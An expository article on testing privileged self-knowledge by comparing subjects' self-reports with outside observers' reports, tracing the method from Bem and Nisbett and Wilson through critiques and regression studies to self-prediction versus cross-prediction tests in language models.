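# Testing Privileged Self-Knowledge by Comparing Subjects with Observers, in People and Language Models

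## The test and the idea behind it

Privileged self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mind gained in a way that nobody else can use. Philosophers have long argued about whether people have it, and for which mental states. Since the 1960s, psychologists have also looked for it experimentally by asking a person a question about himself, asking an outsider the same question about that person, and seeing which of them is more accurate. Since 2024, AI researchers have run the same test on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by comparing a model's answers about itself with another model's answers about it.

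The test includes an outside observer because we cannot tell from a self-report alone how the person arrived at it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) give the example of a man who enjoyed a party and, when asked why, says he liked the people there. He may have looked inward and found that he enjoyed the company. Or he may have thought about why people in general enjoy parties, chosen the obvious reason, and checked only that none of his worst enemies had been there. His answer would be the same either way and could be true either way, and someone who had not been at the party could have given the same explanation.

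### Looking inward and working it out

Philosophers call the special route privileged access. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) uses the term for the claims that self-knowledge is especially secure and that people acquire it, at least sometimes, by a method that only the person concerned can use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a comparative version, in which a person is better placed than anyone else to learn about her own mental states. This version suits experiments because someone who is better placed should give better answers. For example, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues point out in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) that a hungry person knows she is hungry without watching herself, while everyone else has to rely on her face, her words or a physiological measurement.

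Direct access is knowledge of one's own state that is not inferred from behavior, circumstances or general beliefs. Someone who sees wet pavement in the morning knows by inference that it rained, and people can learn about their own minds the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes a person who discovers that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror, and another who concludes that she likes Thai food because she keeps driving across town to get it. Both conclusions may be right, and a passenger in her car could also have concluded that she likes Thai food.

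Privileged access need not be direct. Suppose a man remembers that he has always loathed strangers who slap him on the back, and infers from this why a stranger has just annoyed him. His access to the cause of his annoyance is indirect, because he inferred it, but it is still privileged if he is the only person who has that memory.

People have long disagreed about how much of self-knowledge works by inference. In 1949, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that people know themselves much as they know others, by noticing behavior, and that their advantage is mostly that they are always around to notice their own. In a joke Paul Ziff told in 1958, repeated in an encyclopedia.com entry on *Self-Knowledge*, one behaviorist greets another in the street with "You feel fine! How do I feel?" Hardly anyone accepts the view in that form, since a person with a headache does not have to notice herself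 wincing to know she has one. The open question is which self-reports are like the headache report and which rest on inference, as in the Thai food example.

### How the comparison works

The test starts with a question about a subject, the person or model whose behavior is at issue and who makes the self-report. Researchers must be able to answer the question without relying on that self-report. If the question is what the subject would do in some situation, they can put the subject in that situation and watch. Questions about causes take more work. For example, to find out whether noise in the corridor lowers people's ratings of a film, researchers can't have the same person watch it for the first time both with and without the noise. They have to randomly assign viewers to two groups, one with noise and one without, and compare the average ratings. The difference between the averages is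 the measured effect of the noise.

Next the researcher asks the subject whether the noise changed the rating, and in which direction. An observer, either another person or another model, then answers the same question about the subject. The researcher scores both answers against the measured effect of the noise. The self-advantage is the subject's accuracy minus the observer's, so it can be zero or negative.

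The subject and the observer have to answer the same question, and it is easy to give them different ones by mistake. Nisbett and Wilson imagine an 18-year-old who says that a loud band made a party better. A 40-year-old who predicts how the band would affect *him* will probably say the opposite. If he predicts how it would affect the 18-year-old instead, he may well be right. An observer who reports his own tastes can be less accurate than the subject just because their ages differ.

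The observer's knowledge matters as much. A description-only observer is told about the situation (the film, the noise, the rating scale) but not about how this particular viewer behaves. He has to rely on general beliefs, including what Nisbett and Wilson call causal theories, which are beliefs, usually shared in a culture, about what kinds of things cause what kinds of responses. An informed observer has also seen a record of the subject's past behavior, such as her ratings of forty other films in quiet and noisy rooms. A subject who beats a description-only observer may do so only because she has seen more of her own behavior. That explanation is less plausible if she also beats an informed observer, and it becomes less plausible as the observer's record becomes more complete.

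### Bem's observers

The comparison grew out of an argument about attitude change. In the 1950s the social psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people who act against their views or inclinations without a good reason feel an unpleasant tension, called cognitive dissonance, and change their minds to relieve it. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on tedious manual tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On Festinger's account, this was because $1, unlike $20, was too little to justify the lie, so the students who received it relieved the dissonance by changing their minds about the tasks.

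Daryl Bem, another social psychologist, explained the same result without assuming any tension in *Self-Perception* (1967). His self-perception theory holds that people often infer their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they did and the circumstances. A student who praised the tasks for $20 can attribute his praise to the money, but one who did so for $1 has no such explanation and concludes that he must have liked them somewhat.

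Bem then tested this reasoning on people who had no dissonance to relieve. His observers listened to a recording that described the tasks one student did, the payment and what the student said to the next participant. They then estimated how much he had enjoyed the tasks. Observers who heard about a $1 payment gave higher estimates than those who heard about $20, the same pattern as in the original students' own ratings. Bem concluded, as quoted by Nisbett and Wilson, that if subjects' reports do not differ from observers' reports, there is no need to suppose that the subjects are drawing on "a fount of privileged knowledge."

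This argument from economy is good but limited. Inference from public facts is enough to produce the pattern, but the students may not have made that inference, since two groups of people can arrive at the same ordering by different means. Bem's observers also knew a little more than observers given only a description, because the recording told them one thing the subject had done. And the design had no independent measure of how much the students liked the tasks, so nobody could tell whether the reports the observers matched were accurate.

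In a later experiment, published in 1970 and described by Nisbett and Wilson, Bem and Keith McConnell could check subjects' reports against their earlier answers. Subjects stated their attitude on a topic, and a week later wrote an essay arguing against it under conditions that typically shift people's views. The experimenters then asked what their attitude had been the week before. Control subjects remembered accurately, but those whose views had shifted said they had held their new view all along. They could state an attitude but seem not to have noticed it change, which counts against the idea that people watch their attitudes form.

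The attitude change that Festinger and Bem were both trying to explain has since become less certain. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) reported a study of 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The laboratories gave people either much or little choice about writing an essay against their own views, and left out payment. Attitudes after the essay did not differ significantly between these two groups, although both theories would predict a difference. Writing such an essay did shift attitudes compared with writing a neutral one. The study did not directly test the effect of the $1 and $20 payments, and Bem's method of asking outsiders the same question can still be used even if the effect he first applied it to turns out not to be real.

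### Nisbett and Wilson's criterion of awareness

Ten years after Bem's paper, Nisbett and Wilson used the comparison between subjects and observers to define awareness of an influence on one's behavior. Psychologists had been counting a person as aware of such an influence if she could report it correctly, which Nisbett and Wilson thought was much too generous. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and walks off, the man may say that he dislikes the stranger because of the blow. He would be right, but anyone who heard the story could give the same explanation, because everybody believes that being hit makes people dislike the hitter. We would expect a correct report of this kind whether or not the person looked inward.

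They also had data from an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Observers who had never seen a job applicant's file identified the causes of judgments about her as accurately as subjects who had read the file and made those judgments. This was true even for the one judgment whose causes the subjects reported almost perfectly. So they proposed to reserve the word "awareness" for a "verbal report which exceeds in accuracy that obtained from observers" who have a general description of the stimulus and the response. Bem had asked whether observers could reproduce what subjects say. The new criterion also required measuring what actually caused the response, so that the accuracy of subjects and observers could be compared.

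The definition uses a description-only observer, who is rather easy to beat. A few pages later, Nisbett and Wilson themselves grant that a person will sometimes explain her own behavior better than an outsider can, because she knows how she has reacted before, what she was paying attention to and what she intended. They call this access to content (the facts, feelings and plans in a mind) and deny that it amounts to access to the process that produced the response. By their own argument, then, beating the observer is necessary but not sufficient for awareness of a process. Wilson went further in 2002, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge. He conceded that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses when the conscious self causes them, and that the 1977 argument was wrong about such cases.

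### Four possible results

In an invented example of the criterion, a researcher asks a subject 100 questions about what she would choose. Each question has four options, which she picks about equally often, so blind guessing would get around 25 right. An observer answers the same 100 questions about the subject.

| Subject correct | Observer correct | Self-advantage | What this suggests at first sight |
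|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 0 | The reports are accurate, but an outsider does as well without any inner view |
| 90 | 60 | 30 | The subject has useful information that the observer lacks |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | The reports are poor, and the subject seems to have nothing that the observer lacks |
| 40 | 25 | 15 | The reports are mostly wrong, yet they carry some information that the observer lacks |

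A subject who scores 90 when an observer also scores 90 is more reliable than one who scores 40 when an observer scores 25. But the second subject does better by Nisbett and Wilson's criterion, which concerns where a report comes from rather than how far to trust it.

The result also depends on the choice of observer. Suppose the subject who scored 90 against 60 was compared with a description-only observer. If the observer then sees two hundred of her earlier choices and his score rises to 88, most of her 30-point lead came from familiarity with her habits. The remaining two points could easily be luck on a test of 100 questions.

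Equal scores can also have different explanations. If subject and observer both answer 40 of 100 questions correctly and choose the same wrong options on the other 60, they are probably relying on the same mistaken beliefs. The tie is much weaker evidence of shared beliefs if they miss different questions. Even a clear result doesn't fully settle how the subject reached the answers, because two different methods can be equally accurate, and a subject can outperform an observer by using private evidence rather than direct access.

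### Language models as subjects and observers

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to compute which words are likely to come next. Developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Fine-tuning is more training of this sort, using a chosen set of examples. It adjusts the model's internal settings to bring its answers closer to those in the examples.

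A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer it computes long lists of numbers from the text so far, called hidden states. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, so researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect one piece of information. To build a probe for the tone of a sentence, they run the model on many sentences already labeled positive or negative, record the hidden states at one layer, and fit a formula that turns each list of numbers into a probability of "positive." Aoki and colleagues built probes for tone, moral acceptability and truth, which on average classified about 73% of new sentences correctly. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that a successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use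 it when answering a question.

A model can be a subject because it can answer questions about itself in words, and researchers can easily check its answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ask a model whether its answer would be even or odd if someone asked it to continue a given sequence of numbers. In a separate conversation, they give it the sequence and look at what it produces. They also compare its score with that of always naming the most common answer, which takes no insight. If a model continues such sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" will be right 80% of the time, so the model's self-reports have to be right more often than that to be of interest.

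Models also make unusually well-informed observers. No human observer can have seen everything that a friend has seen of herself, but researchers can fine-tune two models on identical examples of one model's behavior. The subject model then predicts its own behavior (self-prediction), and a different model predicts the subject's behavior (cross-prediction). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes this comparison as the standard test for privileged access in models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results so far. It frames the question much as a psychologist would, asking whether the model has a kind of access that an observer with the same behavioral data lacks.

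Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection is close to Nisbett and Wilson's, but the observer is much better equipped. A model knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and the observer, a stronger model given the subject's training data, does not. In practice the observer gets examples of the subject's behavior instead of all the training data, and Binder and colleagues assume that these examples are roughly as good for their tasks.

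The phrase "nobody else" needs adjusting for a language model because researchers can copy its hidden states and apply a probe to them, so in one sense nothing inside it is private. Aoki and colleagues therefore define privileged access relative to an observer who sees only the model's input and output text. The model has privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode that quantity, which lets the model recover it reliably when the observer cannot. An observer who works from the hidden states is a different competitor, one that psychologists in the 1970s had no way to include in their experiments.

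## Reports about the causes of a judgment, compared with observers' guesses

Nisbett and Wilson backed their claim about self-reports with five comparisons between subjects and outsiders. In four of them, most subjects were wrong about what had influenced them, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. The fifth was the job-applicant experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Critics later reanalyzed its data and came to the opposite conclusion.

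### Subjects and observers who make the same mistakes

In a study of word associations, 81 students memorized a list of word pairs. The researchers had chosen eight of the pairs to prompt particular answers to later questions. For example, a student who had learned "ocean-moon" might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight pairs raised the share of students who gave the target answer, on average from 10% to 20%. The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

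When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said that the words had probably had an effect. To check these reports, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of how many the pair had influenced. Suppose that 8 of 40 students who learned a pair gave the target answer, and that 4 of them would have given it anyway. The pair influenced about 4 students, so if 6 say it influenced them, the ratio is 150%. Across the targets, the ratios ranged from 0, meaning that nobody reported an influence, to 244%, meaning that more than twice as many students reported one as the pair had probably affected.

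The researchers also described the study to observers and asked how likely each pair was to produce its target. The observers' estimates correlated positively with the subjects' reports. (A correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together, from 1 for a perfect match through 0 for no relation to −1 for exact opposites.) Both the estimates and the reports correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' true effects. Subjects and observers therefore tended to agree about which pairs mattered, but neither group identified them better than chance. Nisbett and Wilson gave only the direction of these correlations, so it is unclear how closely the two groups agreed.

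Another study used an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. The 152 students read it with or without a description of the baby's messy crib, and with or without a description of the baby herself. They then rated its emotional impact on a 7-point scale. Neither description changed the average rating by as much as 0.1. Yet 86% of the students who had read about the crib said it had increased the impact, and two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it had affected the impact, usually by increasing it. Students whose copies lacked the descriptions then saw them and predicted how they would have affected the impact. Their predictions were very close to the other students' reports.

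These students were unusual observers, because they had read the rest of the extract and were predicting their own reactions. Observers were in a similar position in a study in which 75 students estimated how much electric shock they would accept in an experiment. Some of the students read an assurance that the shocks would do "no permanent damage." The assurance made no difference to their estimates, but most of those who read it said that it had, and students who had not read it tended to say that it would have.

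The fourth comparison came from the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. In one of their experiments, people overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room, and the more people who heard it, the less likely any one of them was to help. Latané and Darley asked their subjects about this in every way they could think of, but the subjects kept saying that the other people had not influenced them. Outsiders who heard the experiments described also expected that the presence of others would not affect them or anyone else. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that both groups had a motive to deny the influence, since nobody likes to think that something so trivial decides whether they help someone in distress. Such a motive is much less likely to explain the subjects' answers in the word-pair experiment.

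We can't use these studies to estimate how often people are wrong about themselves in daily life, because Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations that would fool their subjects. But most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected not to matter did. By their own account, the two psychologists' predictions were no more accurate than the students' reports about themselves.

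### The causal-theory account

Nisbett and Wilson argue that subjects and observers both rely on causal theories. A person explaining his own behavior judges how plausible a cause seems, rather than consulting a memory of the process that led to the behavior. His theory may come from an explicit rule ("I stopped because the light was changing"), a common belief, such as that people like getting flowers, or a pattern he has noticed in his own life. Without any of these, he can judge whether the supposed cause resembles the effect. An observer who has only a description can do nearly all of this equally well.

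On this account, people overlook causes that don't seem like plausible reasons for their judgment. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 people in a shop to compare four pairs of nylon stockings and say which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, either here or in a larger study with nightgowns, and when the interviewers suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice. A stocking's position on a table is not a plausible reason to prefer it, unlike its knit or sheerness.

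Reports will therefore sometimes be right, and we can predict when. People should explain themselves correctly if the real cause is easy to notice and remember, is a plausible cause of the response, and has few plausible alternatives. They should do badly when enough time has passed for them to forget the cause, or when the cause is something that did not happen, such as a friendly remark that a colleague never made. They should also miss small causes of large effects. For example, insomniacs whom Nisbett had interviewed for an earlier study blamed stress or neurosis for their sleeplessness and overlooked hot bedrooms and irregular hours.

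The account also covers experts, who seemed to be an exception. In several studies, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers reported how much weight they gave each piece of information when making a diagnosis or assessing a stock. Their reports at least partly matched the weights that a statistical analysis found in their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson replied that these experts had learned in training which weights to use and could have stated them before seeing any cases. As a control, they proposed asking a stockbroker what weights the stockbroker next door uses. If his answer about his neighbor predicts his own judgments as well as his answer about himself does, his self-report is no evidence of special access.

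Nisbett and Wilson also made the stronger claim that, in general, subjects should be neither more nor less accurate than observers. To test this claim, they needed an experiment in which subjects got some things right.

### The job applicant's file

Nisbett and Bellows published that experiment in 1977. Women read a long file about a female applicant for a job as a counselor at a crisis intervention center. The file included a letter of recommendation and a detailed interview report. The researchers varied five factors independently. Four were details that a file either included or omitted: that the applicant was clearly attractive, that she had superb academic credentials, that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and that she had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the subject expected to meet this applicant or a different one.

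Each subject rated how much she liked the applicant, how sympathetic the applicant would be to clients' problems, how intelligent the applicant was, and how flexible the applicant would be in dealing with clients. The subject then rated how each factor had influenced each judgment, on a 7-point scale from a large decrease to a large increase. The observers saw no file and answered summary questions. One began, "Suppose you knew that someone was quite physically attractive," and asked how this would influence their liking for the person.

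The true effect of a factor was the average rating from subjects whose file included it minus the average from subjects whose file did not. This gave five true effects for each judgment, one per factor. Nisbett and Bellows also averaged the subjects' reports and the observers' answers separately for each factor, which gave two more lists of five numbers. The correlations between the lists were as follows.

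| Judgment | Subjects' reports and observers' answers | Subjects' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The observers' answers correlated .98 with the true effects on intelligence, slightly better than the subjects' own reports. For the other three judgments, Nisbett and Wilson said only that the observers' figures were very similar to the subjects'. The researchers had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people in a culture share clear beliefs about what should count as a sign of intelligence but much vaguer ones about what makes a person likable or flexible. They had also picked factors with surprising effects. For instance, earlier research had found that people rate someone they expect to meet higher on several traits.

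Nisbett and Wilson thought subjects and observers agreed so closely that they could hardly have reached their answers by different means. The correlation of .99 for intelligence is weak evidence of this, because any two lists that correlate .94 and .98 with a third must correlate at least .85 with each other. Subjects who introspected accurately and observers who guessed well would therefore have agreed closely anyway. The other three judgments are stronger evidence, because there the two groups agreed with each other but not with the facts, as people with the same mistaken beliefs would.

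However, each correlation is calculated from only five pairs of numbers. Two unrelated lists of five random numbers will correlate at .5 or more, positively or negatively, about 39% of the time. If we treat the five factors as a random sample of all the factors the researchers might have used, the −.31 for liking is compatible with a true correlation from about −.9 to .8. Nisbett and Wilson called the subjects' accuracy on these three judgments "literally nil," but five factors are far too few to support such a precise claim. The agreement between subjects and observers is better supported because it was high on all four judgments, although all four figures came from the same women and the same factors.

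### What the averages leave out

Those lists give group averages, which can hide what individual subjects know. Suppose two women, Ana and Beth, both read that the applicant spilled her coffee. Ana finds this endearing and likes the applicant 2 points more because of it. Beth finds it careless and likes her 2 points less. An observer predicts that the coffee will make no difference.

| | Ana | Beth | Average |
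|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of the coffee | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Their reports, if both are right | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Their reports, if both have it backwards | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| The observer's prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ana and Beth are both right about how the coffee affected them, the observer is wrong about each of them by 2 points. But Nisbett and Bellows's method used only the averages in the last column, where the women and the observer tie. They would also tie if both women had their own reactions backwards, so equal averages don't show whether the women have any self-knowledge.

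The observers in the real experiment could not have done better, because nobody asked them about Ana or Beth. They said how they themselves would react to a type of person. Their answers are a reasonable way to find out what people generally believe about spilled coffee, but they aren't predictions about any particular subject.

The problem with averages can explain only part of the result. If every subject had correctly reported how each factor affected her, the average reports would have matched the average effects, apart from chance differences between the groups. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, they hardly matched at all. Either many of the reports were wrong, or the true effects were so small that chance differences hid them. The averages are therefore fairly good evidence that subjects shared some mistaken beliefs with observers, but poor evidence that subjects knew nothing about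 themselves beyond those beliefs.

### Smith and Miller's reanalysis

Smith and Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson's paper in 1978, arguing that Nisbett and his colleagues had used the wrong statistical tests in several studies. They reanalyzed the data from the job-applicant experiment by comparing each subject's ratings with her own reports (described in MacCoun's 1983 thesis, *In Search of Introspection*). They found small but statistically significant correlations. Subjects who said a factor had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings. Smith and Miller considered this clear evidence that people have access to their mental processes.

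Both results can be true of the same data. In another version of the example, the coffee makes Ana like the applicant 2 points more and has no effect on Beth, but both women believe that clumsiness puts people off. Ana reports no effect, and Beth reports a drop of 2 points. The average effect is +1, but the average report is −1, and an observer with the same belief also says −1, so on average the subjects and the observer make the same mistake. But Ana's report is 2 points higher than Beth's, which matches the difference between their true reactions. The observer, who has one answer for everybody, could not have known about that difference. In this example, a shared causal theory makes everyone's report too low, while something more personal explains the difference between the two women's reports.

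That personal information need not come from looking inward. As in Bem's theory, a subject may infer from her own high rating that the impressive credentials must have raised it. Some people also use the top of every scale they are given, so they would give high ratings and report strong positive influences without knowing what affected their ratings. And an above-average rating is a crude measure of how much a factor affected someone, because a subject like Ana may like most job applicants, with or without coffee on the desk.

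The subjects may still meet Nisbett and Wilson's criterion of awareness. An observer who has only the description gives the same answer for every subject, so his answers can't correlate with differences between subjects. Subjects whose reports correlate even weakly with those differences therefore do better than he does. Testing whether the subjects had more to go on than their own ratings would have required observers who saw those ratings. Smith and Miller's objection to the averages still holds, but the reanalysis doesn't establish their claim to have found access to mental processes.

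### Effects that a subject cannot see from one file

Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that made it impossible for subjects to detect them. The measured effect of the coffee is a difference between two groups, and each woman was in only one of them. According to MacCoun, several critics thought it unreasonable to expect the women to detect an effect that the researchers could find only by comparing the groups.

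Nisbett and Lee Ross answered, in a 1980 book that MacCoun quotes, that in everyday life people also usually see only one version of a situation. A student has either a warm Belgian psychology instructor or a cold one, never two who differ only in warmth, and he still has opinions about why he likes the one he has. Nisbett and Ross added that if subjects judged many cases, with and without the factor, they could work out its effect by watching their own ratings, so a correct report would no longer be evidence of introspection. MacCoun thought this was too strict, since most social psychologists accept experiments in which each person sees several versions.

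Nisbett and Ross have the stronger argument about everyday explanations. If nobody can tell from a single case what caused his reaction, then people who confidently explain single cases are claiming knowledge they don't have. But a narrower form of the objection still holds. A subject may correctly report a flash of irritation at the spilled coffee, yet give the same rating she would have given without it, because she made allowances for an accident. Her report counts as a mistake in the experiment, although she was right about part of what went on in her mind. Nisbett and Wilson conceded a similar point about the factors that did have effects. A word pair may have been necessary for the answer "Tide" without being the main cause, so a student who said that his mother's detergent mattered more may have been right.

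Their worry about self-observation is also fair, but researchers can deal with it by showing an observer the same ratings. Later studies did this and measured each influence separately for each person.

### Whether any result could count against the theory

Smith and Miller's most general objection was that no evidence could count against Nisbett and Wilson's theory. Nisbett and Wilson count inaccurate reports as evidence for it, and they attribute accurate ones to people's causal theories, which happened to be correct. MacCoun adds that Smith and Miller saw the same problem in the distinction between content, which people can report, and process, which they cannot. If accurate reports always count as reports of content, and inaccurate ones always count as failures to report process, then no report could show access to process.

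Part of this criticism does not apply to the job-applicant experiment, because the researchers stated in advance what they expected. They predicted that subjects would identify the causes of their judgments accurately for intelligence and inaccurately for the other judgments, and that observers would be as accurate as subjects in each case. The prediction would have failed if subjects had correctly explained why they liked the applicant and observers had not. The observers are useful because their answers measure how plausible a cause seems, independently of whether the subjects' reports were right.

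The charge is harder to answer when it concerns the distinction between content and process. If the subjects had been more accurate than the observers, Nisbett and Wilson could have kept their theory by saying that the subjects remembered what they had been paying attention to, which is content. In 1980 Nisbett and Ross avoided the distinction by asking whether a person is aware that a particular response depends on a particular feature of the situation. An experiment can answer that question, but we learn less from the answer about what people can observe of their own minds.

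### Questions that suggest an answer

Another criticism concerns demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment that suggest which answer the experimenter expects. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up once these cues are taken into account. It also argues that their tests are confounded because they rely on the similarity between observers and subjects, which could have more than one cause that the design can't separate.

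In the *Rabbit, Run* study, a researcher handed students a vivid paragraph about a filthy crib and asked how it affected the story's emotional impact. The question implied that the paragraph had an effect, since few people would expect a researcher to ask about one that did nothing. Students who had read the paragraph earlier and students who had not were both given this hint, so they could have given matching answers because of it, whatever either group knew or believed about fiction.

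The 1981 paper also points out that psychologists already used outsiders for a different purpose, in a method called the pre-inquiry quasi-control. The researcher describes an experiment to people who have not taken part and asks how they would respond. If their answers match the real subjects' results, the subjects may simply have done what they thought the researcher expected. In this method, a match is a reason to doubt the experiment, whereas Nisbett and Wilson treated it as evidence about how the mind works.

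Nisbett and Wilson had admitted that demands of this kind might have contributed to the results of the studies in which the factor had no effect, and that shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. But a general hint that everything matters doesn't explain why subjects and observers in the job-applicant experiment agreed about which factors would raise or lower each judgment. Both groups needed similar beliefs about the factors, or similar guesses about what the researchers believed, to agree on that. The hint also doesn't explain why students didn't mention the word pairs when they answered an open question about their reasons.

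Subjects may still know more about the causes of their judgments than they report. A subject who has noticed something about her own reaction may give the conventional answer because the question invites it or because it takes less effort. If so, her report could match observers' guesses even though she has better access to the cause than the report suggests.

### A partial replication with memorized files

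Twenty years later, Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the job-applicant experiment with 96 business students. They kept three of the factors (academic record, spilled coffee and car accident) and the same four types of judgment, which gave twelve true effects and twelve average reports. Half the students had to imagine they were hiring staff and form an overall impression of the applicant. The other half had to memorize as many details as they could, and learned only afterwards that they would judge her.

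Among the students who formed an impression, reported and true effects correlated only .25, a weak result like Nisbett and Bellows's. Among those who memorized the file, they correlated .97. This higher correlation may not mean that the memorizers had excellent insight into their own judgments, because the two groups gave very similar reports (correlated .85), while the true effects in the two groups were unrelated (−.02). The instructions seem to have changed what influenced the students much more than what they said influenced them.

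Beauvois and Cambon concluded that both groups had reported the same causal theories, and that the memorizers had also used those theories to make their judgments. A student who forms an impression as he reads makes many small inferences and loses track of them. A student who has only memorized the facts has no impression to draw on when asked for a judgment, so he bases it on what he believes such facts indicate. His report is accurate because it describes those same beliefs.

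The study had no separate observers, but the impression group's reports can stand in for them. Those reports correlated .85 with the factors' true effects on the memorizers' judgments, compared with .97 for the memorizers' own reports. Students who were trying to describe their own judgments therefore achieved most of the memorizers' accuracy about the memorizers' judgments. The memorizers may still have introspected, because a student who deliberately applies a theory and watches himself do it would give the same report as one who recites the theory afterwards. This is also another study of averages, and the difference of .12 means little because it rests on twelve pairs of numbers and only half the students in each group saw any given factor.

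### Why the method stalled

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) found in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that this work had soon come to a standstill. Nisbett and Wilson's paper had 2,633 citations by May 2006, but no research program was continuing its experiments. Johansson and colleagues cite several papers from the 1980s, including one by Wilson and Stone in 1985, to show how hard it is to separate all the influences on a report when comparing subjects with observers. They also quote the psychologist Peter White, who concluded in 1987 that the original proposal was untestable for the time being. White thought that nobody could say how far introspective access, "whatever that is," contributes to a report, or assume that more access makes a report more accurate. He expected further refinements of the tests to achieve little.

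Johansson and colleagues tried to avoid the problem with a method that needs no observer. They showed 80 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they secretly swapped the photographs after the choice, then showed people the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed about 28% of the swaps. The researchers compared explanations from the unnoticed swaps with those from ordinary trials, by counting types of words and by statistically analyzing meaning, and found very few differences.

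An explanation of a choice that a person never made can't be an accurate report of what caused it. Since these explanations looked much like ordinary ones, the wording and apparent sincerity of a report are a poor guide to where it came from. But the similarity doesn't show that the ordinary explanations were false. Someone who says she chose a face for its eyes may be right if she really did choose it. To find out, researchers have to measure what influenced that particular person.

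## Human studies that score each person separately

Researchers can find out what influenced one person by asking her to judge many cases instead of one. If she rates thirty job applicants, some of whom spilled coffee, her ratings show how much spilled coffee matters to her. The researchers can then compare her report of what influenced her with her own results instead of a group average, in which different people's opposite reactions can cancel out.

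### Estimating one person's weights

Suppose Mara rates four homes to rent on a scale from 0 to 10. The homes differ only in their size and their kitchens.

| Size | Kitchen | Mara's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Poor | 2 |
| Small | Good | 4 |
| Large | Poor | 7 |
| Large | Good | 9 |

A large home gets 5 points more than a small one with the same kitchen, and a good kitchen adds 2 points to a home of either size. Her ratings therefore follow a formula:

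rating = 2 + 5 × size + 2 × kitchen

Here size is 1 for a large home and 0 for a small one, and kitchen is 1 for good and 0 for poor. The 5 and the 2 are called regression weights. Real ratings rarely fit such a formula exactly, so researchers use a statistical method called regression to find the weights that best predict them. The factors have to vary independently, because if the large homes were always the ones with good kitchens, nobody could tell whether Mara liked the size or the kitchen.

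The researchers then ask Mara how many points each feature added, and ask two observers the same question about her.

| | Size | Kitchen | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights estimated from Mara's ratings | 5 | 2 | |
| Mara's report | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Description-only observer | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Informed observer, who saw her ratings | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Mara is more accurate than the observer who knows only the task. But the observer who saw her ratings can calculate both weights exactly by subtracting one rating from another, and Mara could have done the same. With more factors and less consistent ratings, few people could do this in their heads, although the ratings would still contain the information.

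Most studies measure accuracy by correlating each person's stated weights with her estimated ones, then averaging these correlations across all participants. This method requires more than two factors, because a correlation calculated from two pairs of numbers can only be 1 or −1.

### Conflicting results in the early 1980s

Several groups of psychologists used this method around 1980, and they disagreed about whether subjects had an advantage. MacCoun describes their studies in his thesis. In one, Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with things that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, the women said how much each factor had mattered. Their answers differed greatly from the regression weights calculated from their daily records, and a group of observers gave almost the same answers as the women.

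The regression weights in that study may not have measured causes. If a woman visits her sister every Sunday, her mood may improve on Sundays because of the visit rather than the day. In 1982 Wilson, Laser and Stone ran a similar study but asked how well each factor *predicted* mood, which is what regression weights measure. They again found no sign that subjects knew more than they could have inferred from shared beliefs. MacCoun gives no figures for either study, so we can't say exactly how close subjects and observers were. Still, these people apparently learned little from two months of recording their moods that outsiders didn't already believe.

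Wright and Rip, however, found a self-advantage in 1981, even though their observers knew the subjects very well. They asked 140 high-school juniors and their parents to rank 32 invented colleges that differed on five factors. Each family member then rated how desirable each version of each factor was, based on their own ranking, and estimated the other two members' ratings. Self-reports accounted for 40% more variance than relatives' reports did. (Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, and a correlation of .5 accounts for 25% of it.) MacCoun doesn't say whether "40% more" means 40 percentage points or 40% of the relatives' figure. If relatives' reports accounted for 20%, self-reports accounted for either 60% or 28%.

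Those parents had known their child for years, but nothing in MacCoun's account suggests that they saw the child's ranking. A student could have learned something from his own list that his mother had no chance to learn.

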